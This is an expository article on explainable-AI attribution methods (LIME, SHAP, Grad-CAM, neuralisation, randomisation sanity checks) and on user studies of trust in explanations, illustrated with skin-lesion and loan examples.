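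Changing one feature at a time also misses evidence when another feature is enough to produce the same result. If a lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both, hiding either one does not change the decision, so both get a score of zero.

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature across many cases, and it needs cases with known outcomes. The program shuffles one column, so each applicant gets someone else's value, and records the loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender's tree is right about all past applicants. Shuffling income gives about half of them the other income level, which changes the decision only for those with no missed payments. Accuracy falls from 100% to about 75%, and shuffling missed payments has the same effect.

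This result describes the model's general behaviour and does not explain any single decision. Shuffling a column can also create impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. If two columns carry the same information, the model may lose little accuracy when either one is shuffled, so both can look unimportant.

LIME explains a single decision. For an image, it builds its surrogate model as follows:

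1. Divide the image into regions of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of regions replaced by a reference colour.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that keep more of the original image.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's score from the regions present.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write the usual version as a search for the coefficients v that minimise the average of

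π(z) × (f(z) − v·z)²

plus a penalty on large coefficients. Here z lists the regions present in a copy, f(z) is the model's score for it, and π(z) is its weight. Each coefficient estimates how much a region's presence adds to the score for images close to this one.

For tabular data, LIME varies the values themselves, and the result depends on how far it varies them. Suppose it changes only the applicant's income and weights all samples equally. If the sampled incomes range from 30.5 to 31.5 thousand, every sample scores 0.8, so the coefficient is 0. If they range from 29 to 33 thousand, the coefficient is about 0.17 per thousand of income, and from 21 to 41 thousand it is about 0.04. Belle and Papantonis list the difficulty of defining this range, or neighbourhood, among the disadvantages of local explanations.

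### Shapley values for a two-feature tree

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among the players. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. It first fixes some features at the applicant's values, lets the others vary as they do among past applicants, and averages the resulting scores.

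| Known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| Income only | 0.6 |
| Missed payments only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 |

If income becomes known first, it adds 0.2 and missed payments then add another 0.2. If missed payments become known first, they add 0.1 and income then adds 0.3. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

- Income: (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25
- Missed payments: (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15

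The two values add up to 0.4, the difference between her score of 0.8 and the average of 0.4. Unlike the gradient, the Shapley value compares 31 with the incomes of other applicants, half of whom are on the other side of the threshold, so it includes the jump. She cannot learn from it where the threshold is, or that earning more would not raise her score.

With n features, the value of feature i is

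φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of features without i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average score when those features are known. The number of possible sets doubles with every feature. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a tutorial, uses a bank's marketing model with 15 features, which already gives 32,768 sets. The skin clinic's forest has 1,376 inputs, so nobody could go through all the sets one by one.

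KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. Gjølbye and colleagues explain that it solves the same regression as LIME, but with different weights and no regularization penalty. With four features, for example, a set of one or three gets twice the weight of a set of two.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees instead. Where a tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. Where it splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. If only missed payments are known, half the weight goes to the leaf with 0.2 and half to the leaf with 0.8, which gives 0.5, as in the table. TreeSHAP handles all the sets of known features together rather than one at a time, and adds up the results for all the trees. This makes it practical to compute exact values even for large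 forests.

When features are correlated, the values also depend on how the program fills in unknown features. Suppose a model uses only income, but the data also include the tax each person pays, which always rises with income. If the program varies unknown features independently, tax gets a value of zero. If it chooses values that fit the known ones, knowing the tax reveals the income, so the two features share the credit. In 2020 Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, and the researchers who introduced SHAP, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, described this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and argued that the choice should depend on the application. For a lender's decision, independent variation seems right because it gives no credit to features the model never uses.

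### Rewriting a model as a network

Neuralisation rewrites a non-neural model as a neural network without any training, so that an engineer can apply relevance propagation to it. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, did this for k-means clustering, which assigns each case to the nearest of several centres. The choice between centres a and b depends on the difference between two squared distances, in which the squares of x cancel:

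‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖² = 2(a − b)·x + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

The right-hand side is a linear layer with weights 2(a − b) and a constant. The network computes one difference for each of the other centres and takes a smooth minimum of these differences, because a case belongs to a cluster only if it is closer to that cluster's centre than to any other.

For centres at (3, 1) and (1, 1), the weights are 4 and 0 and the constant is −8. A case at (2.5, 4) scores 4 × 2.5 − 8 = 2, which is exactly its squared distance to the second centre (11.25) minus its squared distance to the first (9.25). The second measurement played no part in the choice because its weight is 0. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes equally exact rewritings of kernel models that flag unusual cases.

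*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel and to k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign the majority class among the k most similar stored cases. The network it uses has a linear unit for each pair of stored cases from opposite classes, followed by two layers that combine these units by taking maxima and minima. The network classifies every input as the original model does, but does not give it the same score.

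This can correct a misleading gradient. In the clinic's two-measurement support vector machine, the stored melanoma has a border irregularity of 1 and the equally dark harmless mole has an irregularity of 0. A new mole with the same darkness and an irregularity of 1.5 scores about 0.67, which classifies it as melanoma. The gradient for irregularity is −0.46, because a more irregular border would take the mole further from the stored melanoma, but someone might read it as showing that irregularity counted against melanoma. The rewritten network's score is 2 × (irregularity − 0.5) = 2, which correctly shows that irregularity places the mole on the melanoma side. However, this explains the classification and not the score of 0.67, so it would not suit a clinic that ranks patients by that score.

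Bley and colleagues ran a deletion test on 11 data sets, recording when the classification changed. Scores range from −1 to 1, and lower is better. For nearest-neighbour models, their method beat both SHAP and occlusion on nine of the data sets and took about as much computation as two runs of the model. On chest X-rays, for example, it scored 0.189, SHAP 0.850 and occlusion 0.880. Bley and colleagues suggest that occlusion and SHAP do worse on these classifiers because changing one feature often cannot change a yes-or-no output. They gave SHAP only ten random orders of features, so more computation might narrow the gap.

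An exact rewriting also needs a structure that suits the explanation method. Hummingbird's compiled trees are exact, but they keep the zero gradients.

### Surrogate networks

An engineer can instead train a surrogate network on the original model's outputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) contrasts this with neuralisation, which needs neither retraining nor a search for a suitable design. A neuralised network is algebraically guaranteed to classify every input as the original model does. With a surrogate, the engineer must measure the agreement, and the result holds only for inputs like those tested.

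Belle and Papantonis report that researchers mostly compare the accuracy of the surrogate with that of the original model. This is a weak check, because a forest and its surrogate that are each right in 90% of cases can still disagree in 20% if they are wrong about different cases. Comparing their outputs case by case is better, but the two models can agree on all the real data for different reasons. If income and tax always rise together, a forest that uses income and a surrogate that uses tax can give the same answers, and an explanation of the surrogate then names the wrong column. An engineer could expose this by varying income and tax separately. SVM-Grad-CAM doesn't need this check, because it differentiates the support vector machine that makes the decision.

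### Features that matter only to the model

A method can suit the model, describe it correctly and still mislead. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to correct for age. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the risk depends on the excess:

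excess = pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

A 40-year-old with a pressure of 140 has an excess of 20, while an 80-year-old with the same pressure has none. Age is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relationship with the disease, but the model has to include it to remove irrelevant variation from blood pressure, so its weight of −0.5 is correct.

Such weights can be large. In another of their examples, two features have correlated noise, and only one is related to the target. If the noise is equally strong in both and has a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives the unrelated feature a weight 0.8 times as large as the related feature's, with the opposite sign. If the related feature's noise is twice as strong as the other's, the unrelated feature's weight is the larger one, by a factor of 1.6.

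Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance among the methods that give suppressors non-zero importance. Removal tests do not reveal the problem, because the model performs worse without the suppressor. Using a simple model does not help either, since a linear model can also give suppressors non-zero weights. In hiring, a non-zero weight on sex could mean that the model exploits it, or that it uses it to remove the effect of sex from another measurement.

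Whether age matters to the blood pressure model depends on whether the measured pressure changes with it. If a clerk enters an age of 60 instead of 40, the excess drops from 20 to 10. But if the patient ages 20 years, their measured pressure typically rises by 10 along with the normal pressure, so the excess stays the same. SHAP gives age a non-zero value because the formula contains it, which is useful to someone looking for data entry errors. A doctor would be wrong to read that value as evidence that age is related to the disease.

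Gjølbye and colleagues propose a remedy called PatternLocal. It takes the coefficients from a method such as LIME and measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output in similar training cases. In a linear example with x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, the best model is x₁ − x₂, which gives x₂ a weight of −1. PatternLocal gives x₂ an importance of zero because x₂ does not vary with the output. On synthetic images with known answers, PatternLocal gave less importance to irrelevant features than the other methods did. It requires representative training data, and altering only a feature with zero importance can still change the model's output.

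### The logic-based criticism

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, objects that LIME and SHAP guarantee too little. A logic-based explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are, with no superfluous feature in the set. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant. His example is a regression tree with three features:

- If x₁ is 1, the output is 0.5.
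- If x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1, the output is 4.5 when x₂ is 0 and 2.25 when x₂ is 1.

For a case with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2, the output is 0.5, and x₁ alone guarantees it. Yet if all combinations of feature values are equally likely, the exact SHAP values are 0 for x₁, −0.0625 for x₂ and −0.25 for x₃. The only relevant feature gets zero because its effects cancel. Learning x₁ first lowers the average output from 0.8125 to 0.5, but learning it after x₃ raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5.

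These values are exact, so better sampling would not change them. Marques-Silva also cites studies in which LIME and SHAP produced explanations that failed logical checks, and attributes such failures to treating the model as a black box.

A defender of SHAP can reply that it is not meant to find features that guarantee an output. It divides the difference between 0.5 and the average of 0.8125 among the features, and learning that x₃ is 2 does lower the expected output, because it rules out 2.25 and 4.5. LIME, similarly, is meant only as a local approximation. This defends the mathematics well but everyday use less well, since most people who see a bar of length zero will conclude that the feature had no influence.

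Logic-based explanations cover every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges this criticism and points to work that restricts the combinations. The explanations can also contain too many features for a person to take in. Finding one is quick for a single decision tree. It is hard in theory for a forest, though modern solvers often manage it, and it remains difficult for larger neural networks.

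The approach also shows that a tree's path can include more than the reason for a decision. Suppose a tree checks for missed payments first and then rejects applicants with low incomes on both branches. The path for a low-income applicant includes her missed payments, although her income alone settles the decision.

### Reading a model as evidence about the world

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, 56 of them in leading journals. SHAP appeared in 94% and LIME in 13%. They counted a paper as misusing these methods if it treated an explanation of a model's predictions as evidence about the real outcome, for example by inferring from SHAP values which smartphone features customers prefer. They found misuse in 42.5% of all papers and 16.1% of those in leading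 journals, which implies about 54% for the rest.

Human coders and a language model classified the papers, and the reviewers resolved disagreements. The figures still depend on how one reads the wording. For example, one of the reviewers' sample claims concerns the importance of features "in predicting" an outcome, which could be a statement about the model alone.

The same mistake appears in teaching material. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* concludes from a chart of SHAP values that customers with larger balances are more likely to open a term deposit. That may be true, but the chart shows only that the model gives those customers higher scores.

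Wang and colleagues also ran tests on 81 simulated data sets with known relationships. The explanations were often right on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main data-related cause of these errors. Models with nearly the same accuracy could produce very different explanations, so they suggest comparing several accurate models and treating disagreement as a warning. They recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

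This error differs from using a method on the wrong kind of model. The clinic's heatmap does not describe the forest, and an engineer can discover this from the system's design. SHAP values may describe a model of customer behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about customers. Only further data or an experiment can show whether they are. Replacing Grad-CAM with TreeSHAP would solve the clinic's problem but would not make the business papers' conclusions more reliable. In the blood pressure example, a researcher who computed SHAP values correctly could still wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease.

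## Why ill-fitting heatmaps are produced and believed

The skin clinic's engineers could have explained its forest with TreeSHAP, which is free and well documented, but they applied Grad-CAM to an auxiliary network instead. There is little direct evidence on why engineers make this choice, but there is some on how people choose explanation methods in general.

### How people choose a method

For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved an explanation method. Of these, 34 had used post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained. The other nine had used only models simple enough to follow directly. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice.

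| Reason for choosing the method | All 43 | 34 post-hoc users | 9 users of simple models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 53.5% | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Popular | 46.5% | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 37.2% | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 25.6% | 23.5% | 33.3% |

Among the post-hoc users, 18 named ease as a reason for their choice, 16 named popularity and 10 named rigorous backing. None of the four reasons in the table is that the method suits the model. Ease is a good reason to choose between methods that all suit the model, but Grad-CAM is easy to use and popular whatever the model is. The sample is small, and about 70% of the post-hoc users worked at universities, so the figures are weak evidence about hospitals or banks. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review, likewise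 reports that researchers often used Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ because the results are easy to visualise.

The respondents' checks would not reliably have caught a poor fit. The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which 44.1% of the post-hoc users did. The clinic's heatmap would often pass this check, since it tends to fall on the lesion. Five of the 34 did not check correctness but assumed it because the explanations matched their expectations. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, about three quarters said the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

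### How courses describe the scope of Grad-CAM

*Explainability methods*, a free online lesson from Carpentries Incubator, calls Grad-CAM "model-agnostic" and says it therefore works on "any model that can be trained using gradient descent". Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the weights in small steps. Taken literally, the definition includes a fully connected network that processes blood tests and a linear support vector machine, neither of which has the feature maps Grad-CAM needs. It excludes random forests, but a student who remembers only the label "model-agnostic" will group Grad-CAM with LIME, which does run on them.

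The lesson also correctly describes Grad-CAM as a method that uses gradients in a convolutional network, but it doesn't repeat that condition when discussing the method's limits. XAI Tutorials uses the better label, "model-specific", but introduces Grad-CAM as a method for deep neural networks in general. Readers can tell only from the steps of the calculation that it needs a convolutional layer. Two courses cannot show how the field teaches the method, but descriptions like these would help explain why most of the audited transformer papers cited only Grad-CAM methods for convolutional networks.

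An exercise in the Carpentries lesson shows how easily a heatmap can lead to a mistaken conclusion. The lesson runs Grad-CAM for class 918 to find where a network sees a crossword puzzle in a photograph of a dog and a cat. It lists 918 as "street sign", but in the network's standard numbering 918 is the crossword puzzle. The lesson then concludes that the network perceives cats and street signs similarly. Readers could not detect the mix-up from the heatmap, which would look the same under either label. A bright patch on the cat also doesn't mean that the network gave either class a high probability, since rescaling makes even a negligible score look vivid. The lesson does warn that explaining predictions this way can be subjective and prone to error.

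### Data scientists and rearranged charts

Specialists also have trouble judging explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a table of US census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model. Some used SHAP with boosted trees, and the others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can inspect each one.

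The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at that value. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, and only four of the eleven noticed the age problem. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the peak at 38 and accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

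Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared as the most important. The two groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or in how confident they were that the explanations were reasonable. Overall, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

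The rearranged names lowered participants' confidence that the model was reasonable, so people had not ignored the content entirely. Those with more machine learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, also gave lower deployment ratings. But for the charts that explained a single prediction, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on the axis meant.

Both tools suited the models they explained, so the study is evidence that people over-trust explanations, not that they fail to notice a poor fit. It also used tables rather than images. Still, someone who can't describe what a chart measures seems unlikely to notice that it measures a different model.

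### Explanations without content

In a 1978 study of empty explanations, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they gave no reason, 93% if they gave an empty one (they had to make copies), and 94% if they gave a real one (they were in a rush). With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether the person gave no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed if they gave the real one. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) takes the result to mean that empty explanations may work because people are not paying attention. If so, a doctor might examine a heatmap more carefully for a suspected melanoma than for the fiftieth harmless mole of the day.

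Experiments on whether empty explanations raise trust in AI systems have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several. In one from 2019, a system recommended healthy choices, and empty explanations raised trust in it as much as real ones did. In another, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

In Shymanski and colleagues' own experiment, 189 participants chose the best age for hypothetical people to start drawing a US state pension. All participants saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group of 63 got no explanation. Another got an empty one, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The remaining group got a useful one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases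 without help.

| Explanation in practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

Useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors than empty ones, which were no better than none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. Their ratings of satisfaction with the practice and the perceived power of the explanations showed neither a clear difference nor clear equality. Contrary to what the researchers expected, empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that satisfaction with a system may not reveal whether its explanations contain useful information, but not the broader claim that any explanation will please people.

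Explanations do not always raise trust, either. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, and found that no explanation increased self-reported trust, whether it reflected the classifier or was random. Explanations lowered trust in the most accurate classifier and made no difference to trust in the least accurate, which users distrusted anyway. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, found that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, perhaps because they were too long or complex. By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that rules, pictures and text all raised trust in a system for Bayesian optimisation, a technique for choosing which settings to try next.

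### Heatmaps that are wrong or unrelated to the model

A heatmap can also make people trust a system less. In 2019 Mahsan Nourani and colleagues showed people an image classifier with either sensible or meaningless heatmaps. Those who saw the meaningless ones underestimated the classifier's accuracy. People therefore notice when a heatmap looks wrong, but the clinic's heatmap usually looks right. If people judge a system by how sensible its heatmaps look, an auxiliary network that reliably highlights lesions will make them trust the forest more, even though the network's heatmaps have no connection to how the forest makes predictions.

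*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the experiment closest to this situation. Participants studied a classifier's decisions, then predicted its answers on new images. While studying, some saw an explanation of the classifier, some saw none, and a control group saw a map of what stands out visually in the image. That map depends on the image, not the classifier, much like the copy of the input that Grad-CAM produces when someone treats the image as its own feature map. The control group made worse predictions than people who saw no explanation. An unrelated heatmap can therefore make people understand a model less well, at least in a laboratory task.

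*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Each received three examinations, drawn at random from 21. They gave their opinion on each image, then answered again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap. Finally, they saw the network's diagnosis for the whole examination and its percentage confidence. The network had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

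The feedback improved accuracy, except when the network was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Trust in the AI fell over the course of the study, which seems reasonable given the network's record. The overall result combines heatmaps and written diagnoses, and part of the improvement could come from looking at the same image twice. Because the heatmaps came from the network that made the diagnosis, the study concerns a poor model rather than a poorly fitting explanation.

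Some studies suggest that heatmaps help. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts reached 81.7% accuracy when they saw heatmaps in addition to other explanations, compared with 75% without the heatmaps. The difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked arousals, which are brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust was 7.3 for an AI without explanations, 8.4 for their own scoring and 8.8 for an AI with explanations. Higher trust helps only if the system deserves it, and one participant, who also performed poorly, showed strong signs of misplaced trust.

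Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations based on example cases or on concepts that a person can name were associated with improvements in both subjective and objective measures. Attribution methods, such as Grad-CAM, were more often associated with better opinions of the system, but their link to better decisions or to automation bias (relying too much on a computer's advice) was less clear. The reviewers describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

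### From acceptance to harm

These experiments give good reason to think that many people accept explanations they do not understand, and that a sensible-looking heatmap can make people think better of a system. They do not establish that ill-fitting heatmaps harm patients. The experiments varied whether people saw an explanation or what it contained, but did not pair one model's heatmap with another model's diagnosis, and most measured opinions or performance on short tasks.

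The argument for harm is still reasonable. Suppose the clinic's forest is wrong about 50 of 1,000 moles, and the heatmap looks equally convincing whether the forest is right or wrong. Without a heatmap, a doctor questions 60% of the wrong diagnoses and 20% of the right ones. If the heatmap reassures her so that she questions half as many of each, the numbers change as follows:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
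|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses she questions | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Right diagnoses she questions | 190 of 950 | 95 of 950 |

The doctor misses 15 more errors and avoids 95 unnecessary checks. Whether patients are worse off depends on how the harm of a missed melanoma compares with that of a needless biopsy, and most people would consider the missed melanoma far worse. However, these figures are invented, and the real size of the effect is unknown. The heatmap does no harm if the doctor ignores it, and it might even help if it prompts her to look again at the right part of the mole.

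Broader research on AI in healthcare makes the harmful case plausible. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting wrong recommendations. In other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the system too little. Two studies found no change in reliance despite added explanations or better integration into the workflow.

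Researchers could test this directly by showing the forest's diagnoses to three groups of dermatologists, one with the auxiliary network's heatmap, one with an occlusion map of the whole system, and one with no map, and counting how many of the forest's errors each group corrects.

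## How to check that a method applies before using it

An engineer can usually find out whether an attribution method applies to a system by reading the system's design, before drawing any heatmap. Tests of faithfulness should come last, because a test on the wrong model can return an excellent score and reveal nothing about the model that decides. The checks follow from the three conditions of applicability:

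1. Write down the question and the output to be explained.
2. Draw the path from the input to the decision.
3. Find each quantity in the method's formula on that path.
4. Confirm that its positions match known parts of the input.
5. List the inputs and components that the map leaves out.
6. Test faithfulness on the system that makes the decision.

### Checks on the design

Two questions about the skin clinic's system, "Why did the forest give this photograph a melanoma probability of 0.81?" and "Does the network respond to hairs and ruler marks?", need different methods. The auxiliary network's heatmap can help with the second. The output should be a single number, and the engineer should record whether it is a probability, a score before normalisation or a difference between two classes. Many methods also need a point of comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists "Compared to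 what?" among five questions that define an attribution. A lender could compare an applicant with the average applicant or with the most similar one who got a loan, and the two comparisons may give different explanations.

The path should come from the code that runs, since a published diagram may omit cropping, rescaling or a final threshold. At the clinic, the path goes from the photograph through the crop, the network and the 96 hand-made measurements to the forest. The heatmap comes from a side branch that leaves this path at the feature maps.

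A quick check is to imagine removing the component that makes the decision. A method fails if the program could still draw the same map. Grad-CAM passes on an ordinary convolutional network, because without the classifier it has no target score and therefore no gradient. The clinic's heatmap fails because it would stay the same without the forest. Eigen-CAM and attention rollout also fail, even on an ordinary neural network.

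For Grad-CAM, the engineer should be able to name the layer and the size of its output, such as 1,280 grids of 7 by 7 cells. She can then check the gradient by changing one cell slightly and rerunning the rest of the system. If the gradient at that cell is 2, raising its value by 0.01 should raise the score by about 0.02. The forest's output would usually not change. A mismatch can also mean that the gradient was computed for the wrong class.

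A user can check that grid cells line up with the image by altering one patch and recording which cells change most. In a convolutional network, the change should centre on the matching cell. If the code has removed the wrong token from a vision transformer's grid, the largest change may appear one patch away. In deep layers the change may spread over many tokens, and a wider spread means that the map's cells correspond more loosely to locations in the image.

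The clinic's list of omissions contains the forest and the 96 measurements. The engineer can estimate how much the measurements matter by replacing each photograph's measurements with those of another and counting how often the diagnosis changes. If it changes for 2 photographs in 100, the measurements seem to have little effect on most diagnoses. If it changes for 40, even a perfect map of the network's contribution should not appear on its own. The count is only a guide, because the swap can create combinations of features that no real photograph has.

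### Randomisation tests

Looking at the heatmap cannot replace these checks. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when a heatmap highlights something unexpected, a person cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. A sensible-looking map can also come from a faulty explanation of a faulty model. *Unifying VXAI* collects ways to evaluate explanations from 362 publications and sorts them into 41 groups.

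*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how faithfulness measures differ in the comparisons they make, how they assess each comparison, and how they combine the results. A deletion test, for example, compares an image with copies that lack some patches, records the model's score for each copy, and averages the scores. Changing any of these choices can change which map ranks highest, so two tests can disagree even if neither contains an error.

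Randomisation tests compare models instead of images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from the observation that an edge detector, which uses no model at all, produces pictures much like some popular heatmaps. They proposed two tests:

- **Parameter randomisation.** Replace a trained network's weights with random ones and draw the map again. They did this cumulatively from the last layer down to the first, and also for one layer at a time. A method that depends on what the network learned should give a clearly different map.
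- **Label randomisation.** Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. It can only guess on new images. A method that depends on the relation between images and labels should give different maps for the two networks.

The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. Maps of the plain gradient changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. When the digit classifier was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

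Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passes, because its maps changed with the weights and broke up into more disconnected areas after label randomisation. The result is less clear on one of their measures, structural similarity (SSIM), a standard way to compare pictures. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

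The formula suggests a possible reason. For matching patches of two maps A and B, SSIM is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If both patches are blank, everything but the constants disappears and the result is 1, a perfect match. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its maps can share large blank areas even when the coloured parts differ.

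### Objections to the randomisation tests

The same formula gives noisy maps good results. Suppose two maps have equal means and each have a variance of 0.04, and C₂ is 0.0009, the usual value for pictures scaled from 0 to 1. Identical maps score 1. Two maps of unrelated random dots have a covariance of zero and score 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.01, which counts as an excellent pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* and argue that the test therefore favours gradient maps, which are often noisy.

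The comparison also included an occlusion test, which replaced patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did clearly better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation had done worse than all three on the randomisation test, so choosing a method by one test alone would have been a mistake.

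Even a faithful map should not change completely. Binder and colleagues write a network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the part that extracts features and g is the classifier on top. If φ does not respond to some pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. Randomising g therefore leaves such pixels irrelevant, and a faithful method should leave them blank. In class activation mapping, for example, a cell where every feature map is zero stays at zero whatever the classifier's weights are. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were also clearly correlated, because connections that skip the layer carry much of the signal. The model had changed less than the test assumes.

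This argument also applies to the clinic. The 1,280 averages give the forest no information about pixels the network does not respond to. But a blank area on the auxiliary network's heatmap is weaker evidence that the forest got no information from that area, because the network may respond there to patterns that its last layer counts against the class, and the hand-made measurements may also use those pixels.

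Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in these checks. If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. The two maps will then look alike even if the method works properly. Guided backpropagation passed the test on tasks designed to avoid this problem. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method should depend on the model it explains, but doubt that the test separates good methods from mediocre ones.

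The result of a randomisation test also depends on how negative values are treated. Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps kept their overall shape after randomisation when the signs were ignored, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost at once.

Later researchers therefore give the parameter test a limited role. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) treats sensitivity to the model's parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 as a complementary check and cites Binder and colleagues' objections. *REPEAT* (2024) uses a version that needs less computation because the original can require a great deal.

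These tests don't help if the engineer randomises the wrong component. The clinic's auxiliary network would probably pass both, because its Grad-CAM maps depend on its own weights and labels. A better test is to retrain only the forest on shuffled diagnoses. The heatmap for a given class would then stay identical in every pixel, so the choice of similarity measure would not matter.

### Planting a feature with a known answer

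Randomisation shows whether a map changes with the model, but not whether the map is correct. To test correctness, a researcher can build a task in which only one part of the image determines the answer.

Yona and Greenfeld made several such tasks. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit, each to 99% accuracy. The correct map for a picture therefore differs between the two networks. In the examples shown, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object.

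In a harder task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. One photograph came from a group of five classes, and it alone determined the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. In the published examples, its maps highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, while maps from a random network and from one not trained on this task highlighted both.

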